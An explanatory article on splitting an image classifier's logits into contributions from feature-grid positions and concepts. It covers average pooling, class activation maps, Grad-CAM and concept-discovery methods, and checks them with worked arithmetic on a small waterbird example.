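# Decomposing an image classifier's logits into contributions from positions and concepts

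## What does it mean to split a logit by position and by concept?

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one class, such as "school bus" or "garden spider", from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. They compute one number for each class, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A logit can be any real number, and a logit of 9 means little without the logits of the other classes for comparison.

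One way to explain why a network chose "waterbird" is to break down that class's logit. One family of methods writes the logit as a sum in which each term corresponds to one position in the network's internal representation of the image and one recognisable concept. For example, the term for a beak at the top left might add 2 to the logit. These sums depend on how the network computes logits from pixels.

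### From image to logits

A convolutional neural network passes the image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the output of the previous layer and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The output is a grid of vectors, each with one number per filter (a channel). According to Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, the grid usually gets coarser in deeper layers, while the channels respond to higher-level patterns. *Wise-SrNet* (2021) gives an example final size of 7 × 7 × 2048, or 49 positions with 2,048 numbers at each.

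Vision transformers cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a vector (a token), and let the tokens exchange information through an operation called self-attention. Every token keeps its place, so the final tokens also form a grid. Karjauv calls the grid in both cases a "spatial feature grid", here shortened to feature grid, and each cell is a position. A position corresponds only loosely to a patch of the photograph, because self-attention mixes information across the whole image and neighbouring cells in a convolutional network draw on overlapping areas.

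Most modern classifiers then average. Writing h(p) for the feature vector at position p and N for the number of positions, uniform pooling computes

pooled vector = (1/N) × Σ over p of h(p)

and a linear layer, the linear head, converts the result into logits:

logit_c = bias_c + w_c · pooled vector

Here w_c is a list of learned weights for class c, one per channel, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Averaging reduces the number of weights a 1,000-class head needs from about 100 million, if it read the full 7 × 7 × 2048 grid, to about 2 million. But the pooled vector doesn't record what each position contributed, so recovering locations requires going back to the grid.

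### What a concept is

The linear head already gives a crude breakdown of the logit by channel, which *VisionLogic* (2025) uses as its starting point. The logit is the bias plus each channel's contribution, which is the channel's value times its weight. But channels rarely correspond to things we can name. One channel may respond to several unrelated patterns, and one recognisable pattern may be spread over many channels. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) therefore treats concepts as directions in feature space instead of as single units.

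A direction is a vector with one entry per channel. In the simplest case, a concept's activation at a position is the dot product of the concept's direction with the position's feature vector. A single channel is the special case where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store high-level concepts along directions in their feature space. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) note in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that the main evidence for this hypothesis is that a single linear layer on top of a network's features often solves recognition tasks very well.

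Doumanoglou and colleagues also point out that the direction along which a network writes a concept may not be the best direction for reading it. Suppose a feature vector has two channels, and that sky adds multiples of (1, 0) to it while haze adds multiples of (1, 1). A position with 3 units of sky and 5 of haze has the vector (8, 5). Its dot product with the sky direction (1, 0) is 8, which overstates the sky. Its dot product with (1, −1) is 3, the correct amount, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the haze direction. Their method uses the reading direction to compute the concept's activation and the writing direction to compute its weight, so each term of the sum needs both.

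A concept is usually a single direction, but some methods allow more than one. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) defines a concept as a subspace spanned by several directions.

### Three sources of concepts

Human labels are the oldest source of concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks that first predict a set of concepts chosen by people and then predict the class from those concept scores alone. For bird identification, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The best bottleneck model was somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network, misclassifying 19.9% of test birds against 17.5%. Because the attribute labels were noisy, the researchers cleaned them by majority vote and gave every bird of a species the same list. A crow whose wings are out of view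 is therefore still labelled "black wings", and no label records where in the photograph anything is.

People can also supply labels for an existing network. The standard method, described in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022), is to collect examples with and without a concept, record the network's features for both sets, and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept's direction, known as a concept activation vector.

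**Text** removes most of the need for human labelling, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives as a main obstacle to training bottleneck models. A language model writes a list of candidate concepts, and a filter trims it. CLIP, a network that places images and captions in one shared space, then measures how well each phrase matches each image, and these scores replace the human labels. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) extended the method to positions by drawing a red circle around each location in a training image, which shifts CLIP's score towards the circled area, and comparing the marked image with every concept on the list. Their lists ranged from 370 concepts for birds to 4,741 for ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs. However, the language model compiles the list without access to the classifier's features, and *Concepts from Representations*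 (2026) objects that some of the phrases will name things the image network cannot tell apart.

**Unsupervised discovery** starts from the features themselves. Stack the feature vectors from many images as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller or simpler matrices whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ Z × D

The rows of D are the concept directions and the entries of Z are the activations. Rocchi and colleagues show that many discovery methods fit this template and differ only in their constraints. Non-negative matrix factorisation requires all entries to be non-negative, so concepts can add to one another but never cancel. A sparse autoencoder trains a small network to produce Z, with only a few non-zero activations at a time. Its dictionary D usually has more rows than the feature vector has channels. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to every patch token of a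 vision transformer, which gives an activation for each concept at each position.

These concepts don't come with names, so a person or another model has to look at the images where a direction is most active and guess what they share. Many different dictionaries also reconstruct the same features about equally well, and small changes to the dictionary's size, the sparsity or the random starting point can produce quite different directions. Two analysts can therefore split the same logit into two different lists of terms, both of which add up to that logit.

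### The general form

Whatever the source of the concepts, the sums share one shape:

**logit_c = bias_c + Σ over positions p and concepts k of weight(c, p, k) × activation(p, k) + residual**

The activation depends on the image, the position and the concept, while the class affects only the weight. A 7 × 7 grid with Benou and Riklin Raviv's 4,741 ImageNet concepts would give more than 230,000 terms per class, so the sum is readable only if most terms are zero or close to zero. Methods try to achieve this with sparse activations, sparse weights or both.

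The bias doesn't belong to any position. When Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) draw maps in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, they keep the bias separate as an offset for the whole class because it contains no evidence from the image.

The residual is the part of the logit that the chosen concepts miss. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) shows where it comes from when the head is linear. If the concepts only approximately reconstruct the feature vectors, the terms and the bias add up to the logit of the reconstructed vectors, and the reconstruction error accounts for the gap to the real logit. There are two ways to eliminate the residual. A concept bottleneck model with a linear head computes its logits from the concept scores alone. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery* adds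 one component for everything outside the named concepts, which makes the sum exact but leaves that component without a meaning. With either method, an exact sum doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. Kůr and colleagues make the same point about their own guarantees, which cover the network's output and leave the meaning of the concepts to separate evaluation.

Methods differ mostly in the weight. In many of them it is a product of two numbers, one for how much the position counts and one for how much the concept counts towards the class. Eisenberg and colleagues built a model in which the first number can take three forms: the same value 1/N everywhere, a value that the network computes for each region and shares among all classes, or a separate value for each region and class. (Their regions are segments from a segmentation network instead of grid cells, but the algebra is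 the same.) *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) lets the entire weight vary with the image.

### Activation and contribution

Each term has an activation and a contribution, and confusing the two is probably the most common mistake with these methods. The activation measures how strongly a concept is present at a position. The contribution is the activation times the concept's weight for the class, which is the amount the term adds to the logit. A strongly present concept contributes nothing if its weight is zero, and it lowers the logit if its weight is negative.

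Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, extracted 16 concepts from a deepfake detector, a network that classifies faces as real or fake. For each concept, they drew one map of its presence and one of its contribution. One concept overlapped mostly with hair. The network detects it, but when they tested how the predictions respond to each concept, it was one of four with a negligible effect. A map of its presence would highlight much of the head in many photographs but show almost nothing about the classification.

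As Doumanoglou and colleagues note, the reading direction alone shows where a concept is present, but not whether the later layers use it. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) encountered the same problem in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* when choosing example images to illustrate a channel. The images that activate a channel most are not always those where it matters most for the prediction.

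### Where and what

Older explanations of image classifiers are mostly heatmaps, which colour the image by how much each area matters to a class. Class activation mapping is a well-known example. A heatmap shows where the important areas are, but not which features in them matter. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, a network sorted three portraits into age groups, and the heatmap highlights the eyes in all three. It doesn't show that large irises led to "3–7" and wrinkles led to "60+".

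A concept score, by contrast, gives a total for "wrinkles" or "water" over the whole image but doesn't show where they appear. It can still be more useful than a heatmap. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 people had to work out whether a classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed along the bottom. Only 52% got it right from heatmaps, but with concept scores they almost always did. Since the caption had a fixed place, a good enough heatmap could have shown whether the classifier relied on it. The result is therefore evidence against these particular heatmaps and how people read them, more than against using location to explain a classifier.

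Adding the terms of the joint sum over all concepts at each position gives a heatmap, and adding them over all positions for each concept gives a list of concept scores. But the individual terms cannot be recovered from the heatmap and the concept scores. For example, the left and right halves of an image might each contribute 3 to the logit, and the concepts "fur" and "grass" might also contribute 3 each. The heatmap and concept scores would be the same whether the fur was entirely on the left and the grass on the right, or the other way round.

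### A running example

The later arithmetic uses a small invented example so that it is easy to check. The example is based on Waterbirds, a dataset that Eisenberg and colleagues use, which combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds so that waterbirds usually appear with water. A classifier can do well on most of these images by recognising the background and ignoring the bird.

The feature grid is 2 × 2, and there are two concepts with these activations:

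| Position | "beak" | "water" |
|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 0 |
| top right | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 2 |
| bottom right | 0 | 2 |

For the class "waterbird", the concept weight is 2 for "beak" and 1 for "water", the bias is 0.5, and the residual is zero. Both concepts have a total activation of 4, all at one position for "beak" and spread over two for "water". The table isn't enough to compute the logit, which also depends on how much each position counts.

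## How does average pooling make a logit a sum over positions?

Under uniform pooling, every position counts for 1/N. The network averages the feature vectors first and scores the average afterwards, so it never computes a score for any single position. But because the head is linear, the result is the same in either order:

logit_c = bias_c + w_c · [(1/N) × Σ over p of h(p)]

logit_c = bias_c + (1/N) × Σ over p of [w_c · h(p)]

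The second line follows from the first without approximation because the dot product of w_c with a sum of vectors equals the sum of its dot products with each vector, and the factor 1/N can move outside. The local score of position p for class c is w_c · h(p), and the position contributes this score divided by N to the logit. Each local score is a sum over channels, so the logit also splits into one term for each pair of position and channel.

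In the waterbird example, the two concepts take the place of channels and N is 4. The local score is 2 × 4 = 8 at the top left, 0 at the top right, and 1 × 2 = 2 at each bottom position. Their average is 3, and the bias of 0.5 brings the logit to 3.5. Pooling first gives the same logit. Each concept has an average activation of 1, so "beak" contributes 2, "water" contributes 1, and the bias adds 0.5.

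A network can apply its linear head before or after average pooling. A layer that applies the same linear head at every position is called a 1×1 convolution. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) puts one before pooling and notes that this is equivalent to the usual order, in which pooling comes first. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proved that the two versions give identical logits when they share weights. When the researchers trained the two versions separately, the maps of local scores still highlighted the same regions, apart from small differences due to randomness in training.

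The algebra also works without a grid. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) applies it to pathology slides cut into tiles, with one term per tile, and gives this breakdown as the main reason for choosing average pooling.

### From Network in Network to class activation maps

In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) proposed average pooling to replace the large fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks, which tended to overfit the training images. Explanation was at first a side benefit. The network's last layer produced one map per class, and each class's logit was the average of its map, with no weights in between. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified 10.41% of test images. With a fully connected layer instead of pooling, the error was 11.59%, or 10.88% with an extra safeguard against overfitting. When the researchers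 displayed the strongest tenth of the activations in the maps, those in the correct class's map lay roughly over the object, although training had used only class labels.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, placed a linear head between the pooling and the logits, and displayed the local scores for a chosen class as a heatmap, which they named a class activation map. To get these maps from existing networks, they had to remove the fully connected layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They tested whether the maps could locate objects by drawing a box around the largest connected area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum. With five guesses per image, their best network got the class or the box wrong on 42.9% of ImageNet test images, or 37.1% with more elaborate rules for choosing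 boxes. AlexNet, an older network trained with box annotations, had an error of 34.2%.

Those figures are impressive for a network trained without bounding boxes, but they don't test the identity, because the terms add up to the logit whether or not they fall on the object. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, give the example of a classifier that recognises trains by their tracks. A correct map for that classifier highlights the tracks, so it does badly on a test of locating trains.

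In the original derivation, Zhou and colleagues wrote pooling as a sum, without the 1/N, so their map adds up to the logit. With averaging, the same map must be divided by N to do so. For "waterbird", the map's values are 8, 0, 2 and 2, while the contributions are 2, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The two look identical as heatmaps because plotting software rescales the colours, but only the contributions add up to the 3 points that come from the image.

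### The bias

The remaining 0.5 is the bias, which belongs to no position. Zhou and colleagues set the biases to zero and reported little or no effect on accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of their proof for convenience. But networks trained by other people usually have biases, so anyone decomposing their logits has to decide where to put them. Karjauv adds the whole bias to every local score. The average of 8.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 is still 3.5, but the top right position now has a score of 0.5 even though it contains neither a beak nor water. It's cleaner to keep the bias separate when explaining a single class's logit, as Eisenberg and colleagues do, but when comparing classes at one position, the biases can change which class scores highest.

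### Why Grad-CAM gives the same map

Class activation mapping needs a particular architecture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted heatmaps from networks with any kind of head, without retraining. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each channel at each position, meaning how fast the logit rises as that one number increases.
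2. Average each channel's gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel.
3. At each position, multiply the channels by these weights and add the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero.

When the network ends in uniform pooling and one linear layer, raising channel k by one unit at any single position raises the pooled value by 1/N and the logit by w_ck/N. The gradient is therefore the same at every position, and averaging it in step 2 leaves it unchanged. Step 3 gives (1/N) × w_c · h(p), which is the class activation map divided by N. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) derives the same result and notes that the factor 1/N disappears when the map is normalised for display. An exact decomposition needs this factor, which makes Grad-CAM's values before clipping equal to the positions' contributions to the logit.

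After negative local scores are clipped to zero, the scores no longer average to the logit. Suppose the example has a second class, "landbird", with a weight of 2.5 for "beak", −1 for "water", and no bias. Its local scores are 10, 0, −2 and −2, and its logit is 1.5. Grad-CAM sets the two water positions to zero, which raises the average to 2.5. The clipped map therefore doesn't show that water counted against "landbird". Selvaraju and colleagues clipped because they wanted to locate objects, and their localisation error rose from 59.65% to 74.98% without it.

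The two methods give different results when there is no pooling layer. Draelos and Carin consider networks that feed the whole grid into one linear layer, so each channel has a separate weight at each position. If a channel has activations of 2 and 1 at two positions, and weights of 3 and −1, its contributions are 6 and −1, which add up to 5. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and gives contributions of 2 and 1, so the total and the sign at the second position are both wrong. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, which Draelos and Carin call HiResCAM, gives the correct contributions. For networks with more layers after the grid, they found no gradient method that could guarantee a map of only the locations the network used.

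### One class, or all of them

A class activation map starts from a question about one class. Karjauv objects that someone must choose the class in advance, and that the map then shows evidence for that class only, however many objects the image contains. Applying the head at every position gives scores for all classes at once, which Karjauv calls a dense readout and uses to examine pretrained classifiers. The numbers are the same ones that a separate map for every class would contain, apart from the bias. What changes is that they are on a common scale, so it's possible to ask which class leads at each position:

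| Position | "waterbird" | "landbird" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 8.5 | 10 | landbird |
| top right | 0.5 | 0 | waterbird |
| bottom left | 2.5 | −2 | waterbird |
| bottom right | 2.5 | −2 | waterbird |
| average (the logit) | 3.5 | 1.5 | waterbird |

The beak contributes more to the "landbird" logit than to the "waterbird" logit, and the classifier chooses "waterbird" because of the water. The "waterbird" map alone would suggest that the beak was the reason, because the map is brightest there. At the top right position, "waterbird" scores higher only because of the bias. Standard classifiers have no "nothing here" class, so an empty position always gets some label.

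In *Re-labeling ImageNet*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) used the class scores at each position as training labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows an ox, a barn and a fence. The researchers removed the pooling layer from a strong classifier and turned its linear layer into a 1×1 convolution, which gave 1,000 class scores at each of 15 × 15 positions. Storing every score for 1.28 million images would have taken about a terabyte, so they kept only the top five predictions, which took about 10 gigabytes. They then trained a new network on random crops, labelling each crop with the scores from its own part of the grid. The network reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.5% with the original labels. Averaging the scores over the whole image before using them as labels gave 78.5%, and keeping the location but allowing only one label per crop gave 78.4%. Using either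 several labels or location alone therefore gave most of the improvement.

### When the identity is exact

The identity holds only if the pooling is uniform and every later step is linear, apart from added constants, and the same for every image. Attention pooling doesn't qualify because it replaces 1/N with weights that the network computes from the image. The identity also applies only to logits. Converting logits to probabilities is nonlinear, so averaging the probabilities at each position doesn't give the image's probability.

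A nonlinear head breaks this decomposition. Suppose the head subtracts 1.5 from the "beak" activation and replaces negative results with zero. Pooling first gives an activation of 1 and an output of 0. Applying the head at each position first gives 2.5 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, which averages to 0.625. To test how much this matters, Karjauv trained the same convolutional network, ResNet-18, with a linear head and with a three-layer nonlinear one. Overall accuracy was similar, at 70.5% with the linear head and 71.4% with the nonlinear one, but the share of positions on the object where the readout gave the correct class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv suggests that the nonlinear head may depend on combinations of features that occur together only after pooling. In a small vision transformer, the share fell only from 49.7% to 47.4%, perhaps because self-attention had already mixed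 the features.

**Normalisation after pooling** is easier to miss. MindCV, a model library, implements ConvNeXt, a widely used convolutional network, so that it averages the grid, normalises the result and then classifies it. According to the documentation of MMPretrain, another library, this order is the default and the official version uses it for classification. The normalisation divides the pooled vector by its own standard deviation, which depends on every position, so normalising and scoring each position separately gives scores that don't average to the logit. Computing the standard deviation once for a given image and treating it as a constant restores an exact sum, but the weights then differ from image to image. One of Karjauv's pretrained classifiers is a ConvNeXt, and if it follows the official order, the identity doesn't strictly hold for its readout.

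The logit is still an exact sum over positions if normalisation happens before pooling, because h(p) is then the normalised vector. Normalisation after pooling also keeps the sum exact if it uses fixed numbers. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a concept bottleneck model that averages a map for each concept, then subtracts the concept's mean over the training set and divides by its standard deviation. Both numbers stay fixed after training, so the sum remains exact. However, subtracting the mean moves the zero point, so a concept with positive scores all over the image can still lower a logit that it normally raises if its average is below the training mean.

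Many vision transformers predict from a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches, instead of averaging over positions. The patch tokens at the last layer therefore don't enter the logit. The head can still score them, and the scores are informative about the image even though they aren't terms of the logit. In one such transformer, Karjauv found the correct class this way at 72.7% of positions on the object.

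### Dilution

Under the identity, each position adds only 1/N of its local score to the logit. The beak's score of 8 contributes 2 on the 2 × 2 grid, but it would contribute about 0.16 on a 7 × 7 grid, where the position would need a score of 98 to contribute 2.

Average pooling can hurt small objects because evidence from the other positions can outweigh theirs. The division alone doesn't cause this, since it shrinks the evidence for every class equally. Suppose that on a 7 × 7 grid one position favours class A by 8 points and each of the other 48 favours class B by 0.2. Leaving biases aside, class B wins, because 48 × 0.2 is 9.6, which is more than 8. *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) gives a general version of this: average pooling preserves the relevant signal perfectly only if there are no irrelevant vectors or if their average equals that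 of the relevant ones. Otherwise, each additional irrelevant vector tends to increase the loss.

Average pooling can severely dilute the evidence that an image is AI-generated, because the telltale flaws may occupy only a few patches. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that appear in random patches and shift the features in a random direction along one line. Under this model, averaging K patches before applying a nonlinear function makes the detectable shift K times smaller than applying the function to each patch first. With a linear head the order makes no difference, so a readout at every position can reveal the diluted evidence but can't undo the dilution in the logit.

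*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) reports an observation by Bae, Noh and Kim that channels active over small areas have small averages, and that training often gives them larger weights, which can partly compensate. But a fixed weight can only suit a feature's usual size. If the bird in the example were closer to the camera and its beak filled two positions instead of one, "beak" would contribute 4 instead of 2, even though a larger beak is no stronger evidence of a waterbird.

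## How are concepts added to the sum when the weights are fixed?

With uniform pooling and a linear head, a logit is already a sum over positions and channels. Replacing the channels with concepts takes one more step. Write the feature vector at each position as a combination of concept vectors plus a remainder:

h(p) = Σ over k of a_k(p) × d_k + r(p)

The vector d_k belongs to concept k, a_k(p) is the concept's activation at position p, and r(p) is whatever the concepts leave out. Averaging over the N positions and taking the dot product with the class weights w_c gives

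logit_c = bias_c + Σ over p and k of (w_c · d_k) × a_k(p) / N + (1/N) × Σ over p of w_c · r(p)

The number w_c · d_k is the class–concept coefficient. It depends only on the trained head and the concept's vector, so it is the same for every image and position, and only the activation varies. In the waterbird example, the coefficients are 2 for "beak" and 1 for "water".

Fixed coefficients make the sum easy to use because one table, with a row for each class and a column for each concept, covers every image. Raising an activation by 1 at one position always changes the logit by the coefficient divided by N, whatever else is in the photograph, so a given activation of "beak" adds the same amount to the logit over water as over grass. If the network treats the two cases differently, the difference must arise in earlier layers, where it changes the activations, and the sum doesn't show how this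 happens.

The last term, the residual, depends on the remainder's direction as well as its length. It is zero when the remainder is perpendicular to w_c, however long the remainder is. A short remainder that points along w_c can add a lot to the logit, so a set of concepts that reconstructs the features almost perfectly may still miss an important part of the logit.

### Splitting the class weights instead of the features

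Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues published in 2018, leaves the features alone and splits the class's weight vector. As Yeh and colleagues describe it, the method uses human-labelled images to find a concept activation vector q_k for each concept in the layer just before the logits. It then looks for coefficients that bring a weighted sum of these vectors as close as possible to the class weights:

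w_c ≈ α_c1 × q_1 + α_c2 × q_2 + …

Only a limited number of concepts may have a coefficient above zero. No coefficient may be negative, because negative weights are harder to interpret.

Taking the dot product of both sides with the feature vectors and averaging gives terms of the form α_ck × (q_k · h(p)) / N, each again a fixed coefficient times an activation, divided by N. The approximation leaves a remainder e_c, the part of w_c that the chosen concepts don't reproduce. Adding the average of e_c · h(p) makes the sum exact. Although e_c is fixed for each class, its contribution to the logit changes with the image.

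Because coefficients cannot be negative, some evidence ends up in the residual even when a concept could have explained it. Suppose the waterbird classifier has a third channel for "tree", with a weight of −1, and the concept list contains "beak", "water" and "tree", each matching one channel. The best non-negative coefficients are 2, 1 and 0. In a photograph full of trees, the residual would be strongly negative, but the explanation would not attribute this to trees. A named concept can still lower the logit, but only where its activation is negative.

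The linear classifiers that supply the concept vectors also have thresholds, which the decomposition of w_c doesn't use. A positive term for "beak" therefore doesn't mean that the beak classifier would detect a beak at that position.

Detectors trained with human labels find more of a concept's occurrences. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained detectors on labels, as Interpretable Basis Decomposition does, for a network that recognises scenes, and compared them with detectors they had found without labels. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was similar, at 0.84 with labels and 0.81 without. But recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that a detector found, was 0.60 with labels and only 0.20 without. Several of the detectors found without labels had the same name, and combining those raised recall to 0.35 but lowered precision to 0.73. So what a person would call one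 concept may be spread over several terms of the sum.

### Concepts with several dimensions

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* splits the features, and keeps the remainder as a component in its own right. The method has four steps:

1. Collect feature vectors from many positions in many images, either of one class or of all classes.
2. Write each vector as a combination of as few of the others as possible, and group together the vectors that rely on one another. Vectors from the same low-dimensional subspace tend to end up in the same group.
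3. Find the main directions of variation within each group. These directions span the concept.
4. Add the orthogonal complement, which consists of every direction perpendicular to all the concepts.

The concepts and the complement together span the feature space, so each feature vector is the sum of one part per concept and one part in the complement. Each part's contribution to the logit is its dot product with w_c, divided by N. The contributions from all parts and positions add up to exactly the logit minus the bias.

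The division is unique only if the concepts' directions are linearly independent. The paper assumes only that no two concepts overlap, which is slightly too weak. For example, three different directions in one plane don't overlap, but a vector in that plane can be divided among them in infinitely many ways. In practice the concepts used at most a few hundred directions in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the problem is unlikely to arise often.

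In MCD, each direction in a concept's subspace has a fixed coefficient, but the concept as a whole doesn't. MCD measures a concept's activation by the length of its part of the feature vector, which is never negative. Two parts of equal length can point in different directions within the subspace and so contribute different amounts to the logit. Suppose "water" covers two perpendicular directions, clear water with a coefficient of 1 and muddy water with a coefficient of −1. On a 2 × 2 grid, a position with 2 units of clear water adds 0.5 to the logit, and one with 2 units of muddy water subtracts 0.5, but the activation map has the same value at both.

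This affects real networks too. Across ten ImageNet classes, the average correlation between a concept's activation map and the positive part of its contribution map was 0.45. The researchers present this as a sanity check, and it does show that the two maps are related, but the correlation is too weak for one to be a good substitute for the other.

#### How much do the concepts cover?

An exact sum isn't worth much if most of it sits in the complement. MCD therefore reports a completeness score for each class:

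η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w is the class's weight vector and w⊥ is the part in the complement. A score of 1 means the named concepts cover every direction the class uses.

The score η describes the classifier's weights, not any particular logit. In the waterbird example, the weights are 2 and 1, so η would be 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 if "beak" were the only named concept. But "beak" contributes 2 of the 3 points that come from the example image, and it would contribute none in a photograph of open water.

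In most of their experiments, the researchers added concepts until η reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared length of the weights in the complement. For one photograph of a police van, the method found five concepts that they tentatively read as windows with livery, livery, blue lights, building and tyres. The first two contributed most of the logit. The complement, which mainly covered the background, was the only component that lowered it. The explanation is readable, but the method only guarantees that the sum includes the complement, which may be large.

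To reach that score for a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the method needed 4.8 concepts per class on average, compared with 146.7 when each concept was a single direction found by principal component analysis. The list is shorter because each concept groups many directions, 44 on average. The method therefore used roughly 200 directions per class, more than the single-direction version, although the paper concludes that its explanations are far more concise. A reader also still has to find one name for each group of directions.

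Principal component analysis also forces the directions to be perpendicular, which changes how the logit is divided among the concepts. For a photograph of a golden retriever, only one of the perpendicular concepts contributed noticeably. Without that constraint, four of the five concepts did, and the method separated the dog's head from its fur. Both sets of contributions add up to the same logit, so exactness isn't a reason to prefer either one.

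Coverage also varies between networks. Five concepts for the class "beach wagon" reached a score of 0.89 in a ResNet-50 trained with the original procedure, but only 0.49 in one trained with a newer procedure. On average across the ten classes, 30 concepts covered less of the newer network than three did of the older one. The newer network was more accurate on these classes (84% against 80%). Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but a handful of concepts clearly won't cover every good classifier.

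### Why a concept needs two directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues keep each concept to a single dimension but give it two vectors, one along which the network writes the concept and one for reading it. The sky and haze example shows what goes wrong with only one. Its feature vector (8, 5) combines 3 units of sky, written along (1, 0), with 5 of haze, written along (1, 1). The reading direction for sky is (1, −1), and the one for haze is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the sky direction. Now suppose a class has the weights (2, −1), so that the local score is 2 × 8 − 5 = 11. There are three ways to compute the terms:

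| Activation from | Coefficient from | Sky | Haze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading direction | writing direction | 3 × 2 = 6 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 11 |
| writing direction | writing direction | 8 × 2 = 16 | 13 × 1 = 13 | 29 |
| reading direction | reading direction | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × (−1) = −5 | 4 |

Only the first gives the right total. Using reading directions throughout reverses the sign for haze. One direction per concept is enough when the concepts' directions are perpendicular and have unit length, because the reading and writing directions are then the same, but there is no reason to expect networks to store related concepts that way.

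In the example, the class weights (2, −1) equal 2 times the reading direction for sky plus 1 times the reading direction for haze. The writing directions gave the same coefficients. Splitting the weights and splitting the features produce the same sum when the concepts span the whole feature space. Interpretable Basis Decomposition gives different terms because it allows only a few coefficients and no negative ones.

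#### Finding the pairs

The method learns both directions from unlabelled images, without changing the network:

1. It learns a set of linear detectors, each with a reading direction and a threshold, so that each position activates only a few of them.
2. It estimates each writing direction from how the features change as the detector's reading changes. Only positions where the detector finds the concept enter the calculation. A position that shows a car seldom shows a tree, and including all positions would mix the absence of trees into the direction for cars.
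3. It pushes each reading direction to be perpendicular to the writing directions of all other concepts.
4. It shifts the features to a point where every detector sits exactly on its threshold, and adjusts the directions until the network's prediction at that point is as uncertain as possible.

The first test used artificial features with three known concepts. The learned writing directions matched the true ones, and the readings had a typical error of 0.06 on concepts whose strengths ranged from 0 to 5. Without step 3, the error rose to 0.31 and the writing directions were less accurate. The artificial features followed the model that the method assumes, so this tests the procedure more than the assumption.

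Nobody knows the true directions in real networks, so the researchers took images containing a concept, altered the pixels to increase the detector's reading, and recorded which way the features moved. In two networks, about 90% of the learned writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that movement. Random directions in such a large space would be nearly perpendicular to it, so the agreement is far better than chance. But a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a coefficient could still have sizeable errors.

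### Contribution maps and the uncertain baseline

Real features also contain a constant offset that is the same at every position, so a detector's reading equals the concept's strength plus a constant. Comparing two readings removes the constant. Doumanoglou and colleagues compare each image with an artificial baseline, built by moving its features along the writing directions until every detector is on its threshold, and then setting negative values to zero as the network itself does. The contribution of concept k at position p is

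(w_c · s_k) × [v_k(p) − v_k,base(p)] / N

where s_k is the writing direction and v_k is the reading, measured from the detector's threshold. A map of this quantity over the grid, usually drawn without the 1/N, is a concept contribution map. The first factor is fixed for each class and concept, and the second depends on the image.

When contributions are measured from a baseline, a concept that is absent from the image can still contribute to a class's logit. If "train" has a negative coefficient for the class "baseball field" and the image has less "train" than the baseline, the product of the coefficient and that difference is positive. For one photograph of a baseball field, the largest positive contributions came from a batter's box, a baseball stadium, and the absence of a train and of a forest road. The maps for the absent concepts show where the network's features differ from a state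 of maximum doubt about those concepts, not where the objects are.

The method decomposes the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's logit. The head's bias occurs in both and cancels. In the baseball example the image's logit was 19.7 and the baseline's was 0.0003, so the difference is practically the whole logit. It splits exactly into four parts:

- the concept contributions of the image
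- minus the concept contributions of the baseline
- a correction, because the reading directions are only approximately perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions
- a residual that no concept explains, which was 0.28 in this example, or about 1.4% of the logit

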